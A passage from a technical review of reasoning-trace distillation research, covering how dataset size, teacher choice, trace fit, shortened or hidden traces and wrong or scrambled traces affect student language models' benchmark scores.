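Muennighoff and colleagues (s1) and Ye and colleagues (LIMO) argued that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples are enough to bring out strong reasoning. The OpenThoughts results suggest otherwise. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15% before training, 34% after training on 12,000 OpenThoughts3 records, 54% on 100,000 and 69% on the full 1.2 million. Guha and colleagues also trained the same model on LIMO and on s1K's questions with R1's traces, and OpenThoughts3 gave better results across dataset sizes. They made more training passes over the smallest datasets, so too few training steps are an unlikely explanation for the lower scores on those datasets.

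*NaturalThoughts* (2025), a study by Meta researchers, used more general reasoning questions and similarly found that quantity and selection both helped. Adding randomly chosen examples kept improving the student model, but choosing difficult questions that called for varied reasoning strategies improved it more per example.

The strength of the starting model can explain much of the disagreement over how many examples are needed. The s1 and LIMO teams trained students with 32 billion parameters. Guha and colleagues list an AIME 2024 score of 56.7% for a model trained on s1K's 1,000 questions with R1's traces, about what the 7-billion-parameter student reached with 100,000 records. If a model can already do most of the steps, a few examples may be enough to make it use them consistently. A weaker model may need many more because it has more to learn, or because its existing skills are less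 reliable.

A smaller comparison fits this explanation. After training on the same 100,000 OpenThoughts3 records, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from about 5% to 37% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, rose from 15% to 54%. On LiveCodeBench, though, Llama started well behind Qwen and finished level with it. The explanation remains an inference, since none of these experiments varied the starting model and the amount of data together across a full range.

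The two sides may also be counting different things. The experiments on repeated answers suggest that a couple of thousand questions can teach a student model a lot if it trains on many solutions to each. This supports the small number of questions in s1 and LIMO, but not their small number of traces.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Separately, they compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. These are the averages on five mathematics tests for the Qwen2.5 students:

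| Student size | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students trained on long traces began to score higher than those trained on short ones somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the Llama students showed the same shift at a similar size. The smallest differences mean little, because solving one more AIME problem raises the five-test average by 0.7 points.

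A long trace gives a small student more chances to go wrong. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that a student can reproduce a step reliably only if it can also produce the text before it. Small departures from the teacher's style add up until the student is continuing from text unlike anything in its training. As a rough illustration, a student that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Long traces do contain checks that could catch such errors, but a small student has to learn to perform them too.

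The effect of model size may partly reflect differences in knowledge. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size. They suggest that small general models lack the background knowledge to follow the traces. They also found that the tokens whose rank among the student's likely next tokens changed most after training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". This is consistent with the student copying a format, but a student learning when to check its work would also write "wait" more often.

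Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated these experiments with the original code and data, and added each student's score before training. In most cases, training had lowered the score, so the original comparison largely showed which data did less damage. That comparison also used only problems that both teachers had solved. This allows a clean comparison of their reasoning, but it removes one of the main benefits of a strong teacher, its ability to supply correct solutions to harder problems.

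For a more practical test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, on which the teachers were more than 30 points ahead of the students on average. Each teacher contributed every problem it had solved. The researchers then looked for tasks on which the weaker teacher helped the smallest students more but lost this advantage with larger students. They found some sign of this pattern in eight of the eleven tasks where training helped when they compared a small and a large teacher, but in only two of ten when they compared short and long solutions. When the teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one's students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples.

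Given these results, the difficulty small students have learning from strong teachers looks less general than the 2025 paper suggested. The question remains open for long mathematical traces, because Kajitsuka and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the students had much to gain. Most of their results also come from single runs on small test sets.

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's traces. They repeated the whole process three times. R1 averaged 91.1 on the four mathematics tests and QwQ-32B averaged 85.2, but the Qwen2.5-7B student scored 47.3 with R1's traces and 52.0 with QwQ-32B's. Magistral-Small scored only 71.0 itself, but its traces worked as well as R1's for this student. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3,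 but its traces brought the student to only 40.7.

Across the five students, the ranking of teachers by their own scores had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking of the students they produced. For teacher size, the average correlation was 0.01. Choosing a teacher from the student's own family was not enough either, since the Llama student did better with traces from several Qwen models than with traces from Nemotron-Super, which is built on Llama. The best teacher also varied by student. For Llama-3.1-8B, R1 slightly beat QwQ-32B.

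Guha and colleagues found similar differences when three teacher models answered the s1K questions. Training on R1's traces gave a GPQA-Diamond score of 63.6, compared with 59.6 for Gemini's traces and 51.5 for traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

### Fitting the trace to the student

If no teacher is best for every student, dataset builders need a way to tell which traces suit a given student. The obvious measure is the probability the student assigns to a trace. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) applies this measure while the teacher is generating the trace. The teacher generates several possible continuations, and the student's probabilities help determine which to use. Before this process begins, the student is trained on a few of the teacher's traces, because an unfamiliar format could otherwise distort its probabilities.

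However, a trace that the student could easily have written itself has little to teach it. When Yang and colleagues chose the most probable of 33 candidate traces for each problem, their Qwen2.5-7B student scored 46.4, barely above the 45.7 from choosing at random. They proposed looking for tokens that the student considers unlikely but still ranks near the top. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

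ratio = Σₜ min(rankₜ, 100) / Σₜ surprisalₜ

Here rankₜ is the token's position when the student sorts all possible next tokens by probability, and surprisalₜ is the quantity that the training loss adds up. Lower ratios are better. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 is familiar but uninformative, and its ratio is 1 / 0.105 = 9.5. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 60 is informative but too unfamiliar, and its ratio is 60 / 6.9 = 8.7. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a much lower ratio, 2 / 2.3 = 0.9, because the student is unlikely to choose it but still ranks it near the top.

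The ratio's average correlation with student results was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.33 for the share of correct answers in the traces. Choosing the trace with the lowest ratio for each problem gave the Qwen2.5-7B student a score of 53.2, a large gain over random selection but only 1.2 points better than using QwQ-32B's traces for every problem. Tuning may partly explain the ratio's results, since each correlation compares just 11 teachers and lowering the cap on rank from 100 to 50 reduces the average correlation from 0.86 to 0.70. Yang and colleagues say they have no theory of why the ratio works.

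Other teams have added their own measures. *LARK* (2026), for example, estimates which of several traces would give the student the most useful training signal. But choosing from existing traces can't help much if none suits the student, so some researchers make new ones.

Lan and colleagues created intermediate teachers by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction model in different proportions. These teachers wrote solutions of intermediate length. A Qwen2.5-3B student averaged 32.3 on seven tests when trained on long traces, 37.8 when trained on short solutions, and 40.2 when trained on correct solutions selected for fit. Training on one long trace for every four short solutions gave 34.6, worse than short solutions alone. Li and colleagues had found that a similar mixture did better than short solutions alone (45.9 against 43.4), so mixing isn't a dependable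 remedy. Lan and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which may have put the student trained on long traces at a disadvantage.

Even solutions written by experts can be a poor fit for the student model. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) collected human solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Training directly on these solutions made the model worse on other problems. Human experts leave out steps that a reader can fill in, and the model apparently needs those steps.

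Mendes and colleagues then gave the model each solution and had it write a fuller version in its own style. A model that knows the result may force its derivation to reach it. To discourage this, they used a loss that moves the student towards the model that sees the full solution and away from one that sees only a list of intermediate results. The trained student improved on three sets of competition problems, and its lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts. This is some evidence that the student gained new ability, although the insights came from people and not from a stronger model.

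In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) started from the student's own attempts at questions that require facts from several documents. A second model corrected the attempts against the documents, and an untrained copy of the student helped select the versions the student could use. A Qwen3-8B student trained on the results answered 58.4% of questions correctly on the training benchmark and 68.6% on a related one. Among methods that selected unedited traces, rank-surprisal ratio scored higher than LARK's method on the training benchmark (56.8% against 53.9%) but slightly lower on the related one (62.4% against 63.0%).

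### The prefix-recovery test

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures fit by having the student continue a partial trace. The student sees the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and writes the rest, four times for each length. Prefix recovery is the share of these 12 continuations that reach the right answer. For example, a student that succeeds once after seeing a quarter of the solution, twice after half and four times after three quarters has a prefix recovery of 7/12, or 58%.

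On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. The researchers labelled half of these solutions fragile because the smallest student had a low success rate on them, and it handled the rest well, so the set isn't typical. Most of the improvement came from the fragile half, where recovery rose from 48% for the smallest student to 85% for the largest.

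For the smallest student, the gap between the two halves shrank from 66 points after a quarter of the solution to 23 points after three quarters. The student could often finish the last part of a fragile solution but had trouble getting that far by itself.

A high recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that the trace suits the student, because a student that can solve the problem unaided will often finish correctly whatever it has read. *Beyond Imitation* reports that the student's existing success rate and the length of the solution together explain about 60% of the variation in recovery. The training solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the results may not carry over to long traces.

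One experiment compared ordinary imitation with a method that also uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. On a set of difficult problems, this method beat imitation by 15.8 points when the training solutions were fragile and by 8.8 points when they were stable. Measuring how fragile solutions are can therefore help identify where a richer training signal is worth using. The experiment did not test whether choosing traces with high recovery produces better students, which would require training students on traces selected that way.

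### From better scores to causes

Retraining experiments give direct evidence about which data raises a particular student's scores on particular tests, which may be all that matters to someone building a dataset. But the best choice at one step may depend on the choices at other steps. Guha and colleagues tested their answer filters on R1's traces before changing the teacher to QwQ-32B, so a filter that didn't help with R1's traces might still have helped with the final data. Their scaling curves also have dips and jumps that retraining and retesting didn't fully explain.

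It is harder to establish why one dataset works better than another. Replacing R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher changes the length, wording, accuracy and order of the reasoning all at once. The new traces might teach skills the student lacked, prompt it to use skills it already had, or be easier to copy. Measuring how closely a trace matches the student's own predictions doesn't resolve this, since a close match could help in any of these ways. To separate the explanations, researchers need traces that differ in one known respect, such as the traces with wrong answers that Yu and colleagues used to train their students.

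## Experiments on how much of the reasoning to show

Removing part of a trace is the simplest way to change it in one known respect. Researchers keep the questions fixed, train one student model on the full traces and others on shortened traces, summaries or only the answers, and then compare their scores.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!*, by Hsieh and colleagues, is an early version of this test. Setting λ to zero in their loss leaves ordinary training on labels, so any gain from a positive λ comes from the rationales. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters trained with rationales on 80% of the data beat PaLM, the far larger model that generated them. Trained only on labels, the same student struggled to match PaLM even with all of the data.

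Unlike these students, most later ones also write a trace during the test. Their scores therefore combine what they learned from the traces with the benefit of having room to work out the answer. Students trained on answers alone usually lack that room.

### Full, shortened and missing traces

*Compress-Distill* reports the largest comparison of this kind. Two teachers each produced about 280,000 correct traces, mostly for medical multiple-choice questions and algebra word problems. Two other models then rewrote every trace, keeping the essential steps but cutting the average length to between 9% and 21% of the original. The researchers trained four students, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, for one pass over each version.

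They also tested a cruder way of shortening the traces, cutting each one off at the length of its shorter rewrite and keeping the final answer. If rewriting helps only because shorter text is easier to learn, the cut-off traces should work as well as the rewrites.

The table gives overall accuracy for students trained on traces from the larger teacher, Qwen3.5-397B. These students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

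| Student | Full trace | Rewritten to 14% | Rewritten to 9% | Cut off | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Students trained on rewritten traces kept between 89% and 96% of that accuracy with much less computation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the longer rewrites reduced the training data from 635 million tokens to 102 million and the training time from 2.7 hours to 0.8. The student's average response also shrank from 1,827 tokens to 223, while its accuracy fell by three points.

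The overall scores combine subjects with very different results. Without traces, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 31.9% on mathematics, but only from 94.5% to 91.1% on science. The science questions are multiple-choice and mostly test knowledge, which the student may well have had before training. Word problems need intermediate results, which a student that answers immediately can't write down. The Llama student trained on answers alone averaged two tokens per response. Much of the gap in mathematics therefore probably comes from the student not writing out its work during the test, and the experiment can't show how much it also failed to learn.

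Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.2% on mathematics after training on the cut-off traces, compared with 88.9% after training on rewrites of the same length. A cut-off trace has the right tone but often ends before the important calculation. This is some evidence that students learn more than style from traces, although a student trained on cut-off traces may also learn to stop thinking too early.

Full traces had the advantage of supplying more training tokens, regardless of their content, because every student made one pass over its data. With the Qwen teacher, students given full traces trained on about five to nine times as many tokens as those given rewrites. With the other teacher, gpt-oss-120b, whose original traces were shorter, they trained on three to five times as many. More passes over the rewritten traces might have closed some of the gap. Errors introduced by the rewriting are a less likely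 explanation for it, since a model used as a judge found about 98% of the rewrites consistent with the originals.

In one exception to the advantage of full traces, the Llama student scored 45.8% on mathematics with full traces from the Qwen teacher and 58.1% with the longer rewrites. With full traces, it hit the 8,192-token limit on 15% of all test questions, so it often ran out of room before answering. This fits the earlier finding by Li, Yue and colleagues that small students can struggle with long traces.

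The answer-only results also need careful interpretation. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell to 55.0%, and almost every response ran to the length limit. The student's output format had broken down, so its score is a poor measure of how much the missing reasoning would have helped.

OpenAI made a similar comparison on coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students given exact traces did better than students given high-level summaries, even after light reinforcement learning, which gives a student a chance to find the missing steps through its own attempts. A longer round of reinforcement learning might still have closed the gap.

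OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to models whose traces it hides. It published the comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026 on preventing others from copying its models' abilities. The result is easier to believe because its direction agrees with *Compress-Distill*. But O'Shei gives no scores, and a two-point advantage would be a much weaker reason to hide traces than a twenty-point advantage.

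### Learning from actions alone

The strongest counter-evidence comes from agents. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained two student models on records of a teacher model carrying out long tasks. The experiments used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday applications for a user, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes reported problems in real software projects. Each turn in a record contains a short piece of reasoning, an action and its result.

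One version of the training data kept the teacher's reasoning. Another left the reasoning block empty and trained the student only on the actions. A third also left the block empty but added a summary of the reasoning, at most two sentences long, between the block and the action. During the test, every student could reason before acting. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three runs, with the open model Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher.

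| Student and test | Before training | Full reasoning | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 7.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 11.5 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 21.7 |

Training on the teacher's actions alone, with no reasoning in any example, improved both students on both tests. The students still reasoned when tested, combining their own reasoning with the teacher's way of acting.

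Training on the teacher's full reasoning beat training on actions alone by 11 points in one setting and 7 in another, and the two were within three points of each other in the rest. Summaries gave the highest average in every setting, but their lead over full reasoning was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. Training on actions alone was also fragile, since either of two changes to the training data left the smaller student no better on AppWorld than before training.

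Kopiczko and colleagues' good results with summaries are consistent with OpenAI's, because the summaries helped when they explained the action and left the student's own reasoning alone. When the researchers instead put the summaries inside the reasoning block, in place of the teacher's full reasoning, the smaller student completed 23.4% of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 29.2% with full reasoning. OpenAI also found that summaries did worse as a replacement for the full trace.

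Training also changed how the students reasoned. Before training, the smaller student's reasoning on AppWorld had a median length of 541 tokens per turn, and 98% of its reasoning blocks in the first two turns of a task contained the word "Wait". After training on the teacher's full reasoning, the median fell to 70 tokens, close to the teacher's 66, and "Wait" appeared in only 5% of those blocks. After training on actions alone, the median was 219 tokens and "Wait" still appeared in 90%. Imitating traces transfers their style, which here made the student terser. But the student trained on actions alone kept its own style and also got better at the tasks, so improvement doesn't require a change of style.

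### Why agents may differ from mathematics

Deleting the reasoning from an agent's record removes much less than deleting it from a mathematics record, because the agent's actions form a kind of worked solution. For the earlier question about numbers divisible by 3 or 5, a mathematics record without the reasoning contains only the answer, 40. If an agent solved the same problem with a calculator, its record would still contain each count it requested and the results 33, 19 and 6.

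The amount of reasoning left hidden also differs between datasets. The AppWorld training records average about 14 turns with 124 tokens of reasoning per turn, and the SWE-bench records average 36 turns with 81 tokens per turn. A single mathematics record often runs to thousands of tokens, and its trace includes most of the steps.

An agent also gets feedback. If it calls an application incorrectly, it receives an error message and can try again. A student model solving a competition problem without such feedback has to notice its own mistakes, which is one of the habits a long trace might teach.

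Finally, these students could already reason. The smaller one scored 74.7% on AIME 2025 before Kopiczko and colleagues trained it, but it completed very few of the agent tasks. It may have lacked knowledge of how to act in these environments, and perhaps persistence, both of which can be learned from the teacher's actions. On SWE-bench it averaged 10 turns per task before training and 58 after training on actions, while the teacher averaged 44. The experiment doesn't show that training on actions or answers would teach reasoning to a model that couldn't already reason.

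For the same reason, it doesn't contradict the *Compress-Distill* result on mathematics. But it does weaken the argument that hiding traces protects a model's abilities from being copied, since Kopiczko and colleagues found gains from a teacher with hidden reasoning as well.

### Training a reasoning model on ordinary instruction data

The reverse experiment takes a model that already writes reasoning traces and trains it on responses without them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, one of the student models DeepSeek released with R1. The training data was a set of chemistry questions with responses that contained an explanation and a final answer, but no separate reasoning trace.

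Every training example goes straight to the response without a reasoning trace, so minimizing the training loss makes the model more likely to skip the trace too. Developers can represent the missing trace with an empty pair of tags or leave the tags out, and the researchers tested both.

They tested the models every 100 training steps on chemistry, on GSM8K and on a set of coding problems, using 256 questions from each. Besides accuracy, they measured the valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete trace that isn't empty and that a program can separate from the answer. They sorted the other responses by whether the trace was empty, missing or cut short. They also calculated accuracy on only the responses with a valid trace. The measures fit together like this:

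overall accuracy = V × A₁ + (1 − V) × A₂

Here V is the valid reasoning rate, A₁ is accuracy on responses with a valid trace and A₂ is accuracy on the rest. If V falls while A₁ stays high, the model can still reason well but does it less often.

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces, however the training data represented the missing reasoning. Their accuracy still rose, to between 50% and 57%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem. The models may still have done some reasoning in the visible response, because they had learned to give an explanation before the answer.

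The effect also spread to subjects outside the training data. With empty tags, the default for Qwen3-8B, its valid reasoning rate on GSM8K fell to 60% and its accuracy to 80%. Accuracy was 98% on responses with valid traces, which implies about 53% on the rest. This comparison may exaggerate the value of the trace, because the model might have skipped it more often on questions it would have got wrong anyway. Nemotron-7B kept nearly all of its traces on GSM8K, and the effect was generally weaker on coding problems.

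Small formatting choices made a large difference. Llama-R1-8B stopped producing valid traces on chemistry when the training data omitted the tags, but 71% of its responses had valid traces when the data included empty tags. Qwen3-8B did better without the tags. For both models, the default format did more harm. Olmo-3-7B mostly failed differently, starting traces that it didn't complete.

These results show that a few hundred or a few thousand training steps can suppress a model's habit of writing a trace, while the model remains accurate whenever it does reason. The habit can therefore be largely separate from the ability to reason. This fits the view that training on traces mostly changes when a model uses its abilities, but losing the habit quickly doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new when it acquired it.

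### Keeping the traces

The cheapest remedy tested in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* keeps the empty tags in the training examples but excludes them from the loss. The model still learns from the response, but training no longer rewards it for writing an empty trace. The researchers also tried a stricter version that computed the loss only on the final response, and a more expensive alternative in which GPT-5-mini wrote a short trace for each training example.

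All three methods preserved most of Qwen3-8B's and Nemotron-7B's traces on GSM8K and code. On chemistry, Qwen3-8B reached 55% accuracy with the teacher's traces and at most 47% when the empty tags didn't count. Nemotron-7B showed the reverse, reaching 49% with the teacher's traces and 56% when only the response counted. The teacher's traces kept Llama-R1-8B's valid reasoning rate close to 100% on all three tests.

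For Olmo-3-7B, however, the teacher's traces were the worst remedy. Its valid reasoning rate on GSM8K ended at 22%, compared with 69% when the empty tags didn't count. Adding traces to a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep writing them properly. These traces were concise summaries written with the answer in view, so the result may not apply to long traces.

The study of agents is consistent with this pattern. Kopiczko and colleagues also excluded the empty reasoning block from the loss, which helps explain why their student models kept reasoning after training on examples that contained no reasoning.

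Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested another remedy on an Olmo-3-7B reasoning model, using medical questions without reasoning traces. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response length from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. They then used the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy received the question and an example response, while the student copy received only the question and generated its own response. Training moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Accuracy rose to 43.7%, and responses still averaged 4,180 tokens.

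This is a form of on-policy distillation, and it took roughly four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to get a model that didn't reason to write explicit traces. Their method can preserve a model's existing habit of writing traces, but examples without traces seem to be a poor way to create that habit.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Developers can train one model to answer either with a reasoning trace or directly. Each prompt appears in the training data with two responses, one with a trace and one without, and an instruction before the prompt specifies which to write. Because the instruction is part of the input, the model can learn both behaviors without one kind of example undoing what the other teaches. NVIDIA used paired data of this kind for its Llama-Nemotron models.

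A switch allows an unusually close comparison, because the parameters are the same in both modes. In the replication of Nemotron-Nano-8B by Guha and colleagues, turning reasoning off had very different effects on two tests:

| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 45.3% | 2.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4% | 67.1% |

The AIME result suggests that training on traces didn't teach the model to reach these answers without writing out the work. With reasoning off, it did about as badly as an ordinary instruction model of its size. The direct responses in the training data may have contributed to the drop by teaching the model to keep its solutions short, so the result may understate how well it could do without a separate trace.

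The coding result is harder to interpret. Perhaps writing a program needs less advance reasoning, since the code sets out the steps and the computer does the calculations. But that would mean the model had become almost equally good at coding with and without a trace, which would be remarkable for its size. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) lists a LiveCodeBench score of only 11.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction model with the same number of parameters. (That score is for problems from August 2024 to February 2025, so it isn't directly comparable with the replication's.)

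More likely, the switch didn't work on coding prompts, and the model kept reasoning in its visible response or in code comments. NVIDIA's table isn't enough to confirm this, because it gives Nemotron-Nano's LiveCodeBench score with reasoning on (46.6%) but not off. A simple check would be to count the tokens the model wrote before its final program in each mode. If the counts are similar, both coding scores probably measure the model while it is reasoning.

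## Experiments with wrong, scrambled and meaningless reasoning

Deleting a trace changes its length as well as its content. A sharper test keeps most of the text but damages it. In the earlier example about numbers divisible by 3 or 5, a researcher could change the 19 multiples of 5 to 18 and carry the error through to a wrong answer, so that the steps still follow from one another. The researcher could also keep every sentence but move "Wait, the question has 'but not both'" to the front, before the 46 it corrects has appeared. A third option is to keep the question and its answer, 40, but pair them with a trace about a different problem. All three changes should do harm if students learn from the content of each step, but should matter little if they copy only the look of a trace.

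### Damaged steps and damaged order

Li, Cao and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training on altered versions of those traces.

The researchers changed the content of the steps by replacing digits with random ones, removing words such as "wait" and "but", or using the same number of traces with wrong final answers instead. In other tests, they changed how the steps fit together. A Llama model cut each trace wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or changed course, and the researchers shuffled the pieces, deleted them, or replaced them with pieces from other traces. They left the clean solution after the trace intact in these tests.

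The average in the table covers MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Intact | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
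| 33% of steps shuffled | 85.6 | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 84.2 | 26.7 | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the average before training, but the four scores it lists average 54.2. With the lower figure, fully shuffled traces helped by about 2 points instead of doing slight harm.)

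Li and colleagues conclude that structure is what matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The scores support the claim about structure better than the claim about content. Training on intact traces raised the average by 12 points, and training on traces with wrong answers raised it by about 3 points less. Most of that difference comes from three AIME problems, so it could be noise. Removing 20% of the reasoning words also gave a lower average (62.3) than removing half of them (65.9), which is hard to explain except as noise. The experiment shows that these changes leave most of the gain in place, but it is too noisy to show that they do no harm.

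The contrast between structure and content also depends on how much of the reasoning is changed. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered scores no more than randomising 70% of the digits, and replacing a third of the steps (63.7) lowered them no more than using wrong answers. Structural changes were clearly more harmful than content changes only when they reached two thirds of the steps.

The student most clearly copied the format when 67% of the steps were deleted. It used 45 times as many reasoning words and 9 times as many tokens as before training, but its average score was no higher. Deleting steps also shortens the training traces, which could explain some of the harm, but replacing steps keeps the length roughly the same and did even more damage.

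After training on shuffled steps, students began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. A student trained on replaced steps would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". So students copy the structure of the reasoning they are trained on even when it is absurd, but they become more accurate only if that structure is coherent.

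### Why random digits do so little harm

A student can learn mathematics from traces in which 70% of the digits are random because random errors largely cancel out in training. Suppose the correct next digit is 4. With 70% of digits replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the training text still has a 4 there 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the 70%). Each of the other nine digits appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these proportions exactly and wrote the most likely digit would still write 4.

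When all the digits are random, the correct digit has the same 10% chance as any other. This probably explains why the average falls from 62.0 to 2.7 instead of declining gradually. It also means 2.7 is a poor measure of how well the student reasons, because the student has learned to write random numbers.

Shuffling the steps damages a trace's content as well as its order. The wording of each step is unchanged, but the student can no longer learn how a step follows from the earlier ones. In the example about multiples, the line "33 + 19 − 6 = 46" depends on three counts made earlier. If that line comes first, training rewards the student for producing the counts before it has worked them out. Traces with wrong answers usually keep the links between steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that steps need to follow from the preceding text than that their content is unimportant.

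Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, conclude that distilled reasoning relies significantly on surface-level patterns. They identified structural and verbal patterns in successful reasoning traces and built a synthetic dataset to reproduce them. Student models trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as those trained on traces from reasoning models. Performance increased even when the synthetic traces led to wrong answers.

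But the patterns they reproduced were partly structural. A synthetic trace that checks a result at a sensible moment also shows when to check. Li and colleagues separated the effects of wording and structure more clearly, at least for one large student. Most of the gain remained when they removed the reasoning words, and a student that used those words heavily without connected steps gained nothing. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that students benefit from the words themselves.

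### Training only on wrong answers

Yu and colleagues tested training on wrong answers at a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 reached the correct answer and 25,778 didn't. They then trained four student models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on each set separately.

The wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain from correct ones on five mathematics tests, averaged over the students and two versions of the training loss. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct traces and to 43.2% with wrong ones. These scores average 16 attempts at each problem, so they are much less noisy than those in the table above. The traces were fairly short, at 1,337 tokens on average, but the result was similar with traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode (46.5% with correct traces and 44.4%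 with wrong ones) and with a Gemma model as the teacher. This agrees with the OpenThoughts experiments, where discarding wrong answers brought no clear benefit.

The result was weaker than average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only student from outside the Qwen family. Its score rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with correct traces and to 26.7% with wrong ones under the standard loss, so the wrong traces produced only 79% of the gain from correct ones. With the alternative loss, they produced 95%.

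The two sets also differ in problem difficulty and size. The wrong traces must come disproportionately from hard problems, which Guha and colleagues found make better training data, and the set of wrong traces is 16% larger. Both differences could offset some of the harm from the errors.

Adding wrong traces can help when a developer has few correct ones. A student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4%, and adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised the average to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

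### The Behavioral Hypothesis

To explain these results, Yu and colleagues propose that students benefit mainly from learning the behaviours in a trace, such as splitting up a problem and keeping a long derivation going. They call this the Behavioral Hypothesis, and they distinguish these behaviours from the facts in a trace, such as theorems, conditions and intermediate results.

Qwen3-4B-Base improved on the problems it trained on even when the traces were wrong, which is evidence against the idea that students memorise the facts instead, since memorising wrong traces should have made it do badly on those problems. It solved about 13% of them before training, 34.6% after training on wrong traces and 36.4% after training on correct ones. However, the test is weaker than it looks, because many problems had several wrong traces, probably with different answers, so there was often no single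 wrong answer to memorise.

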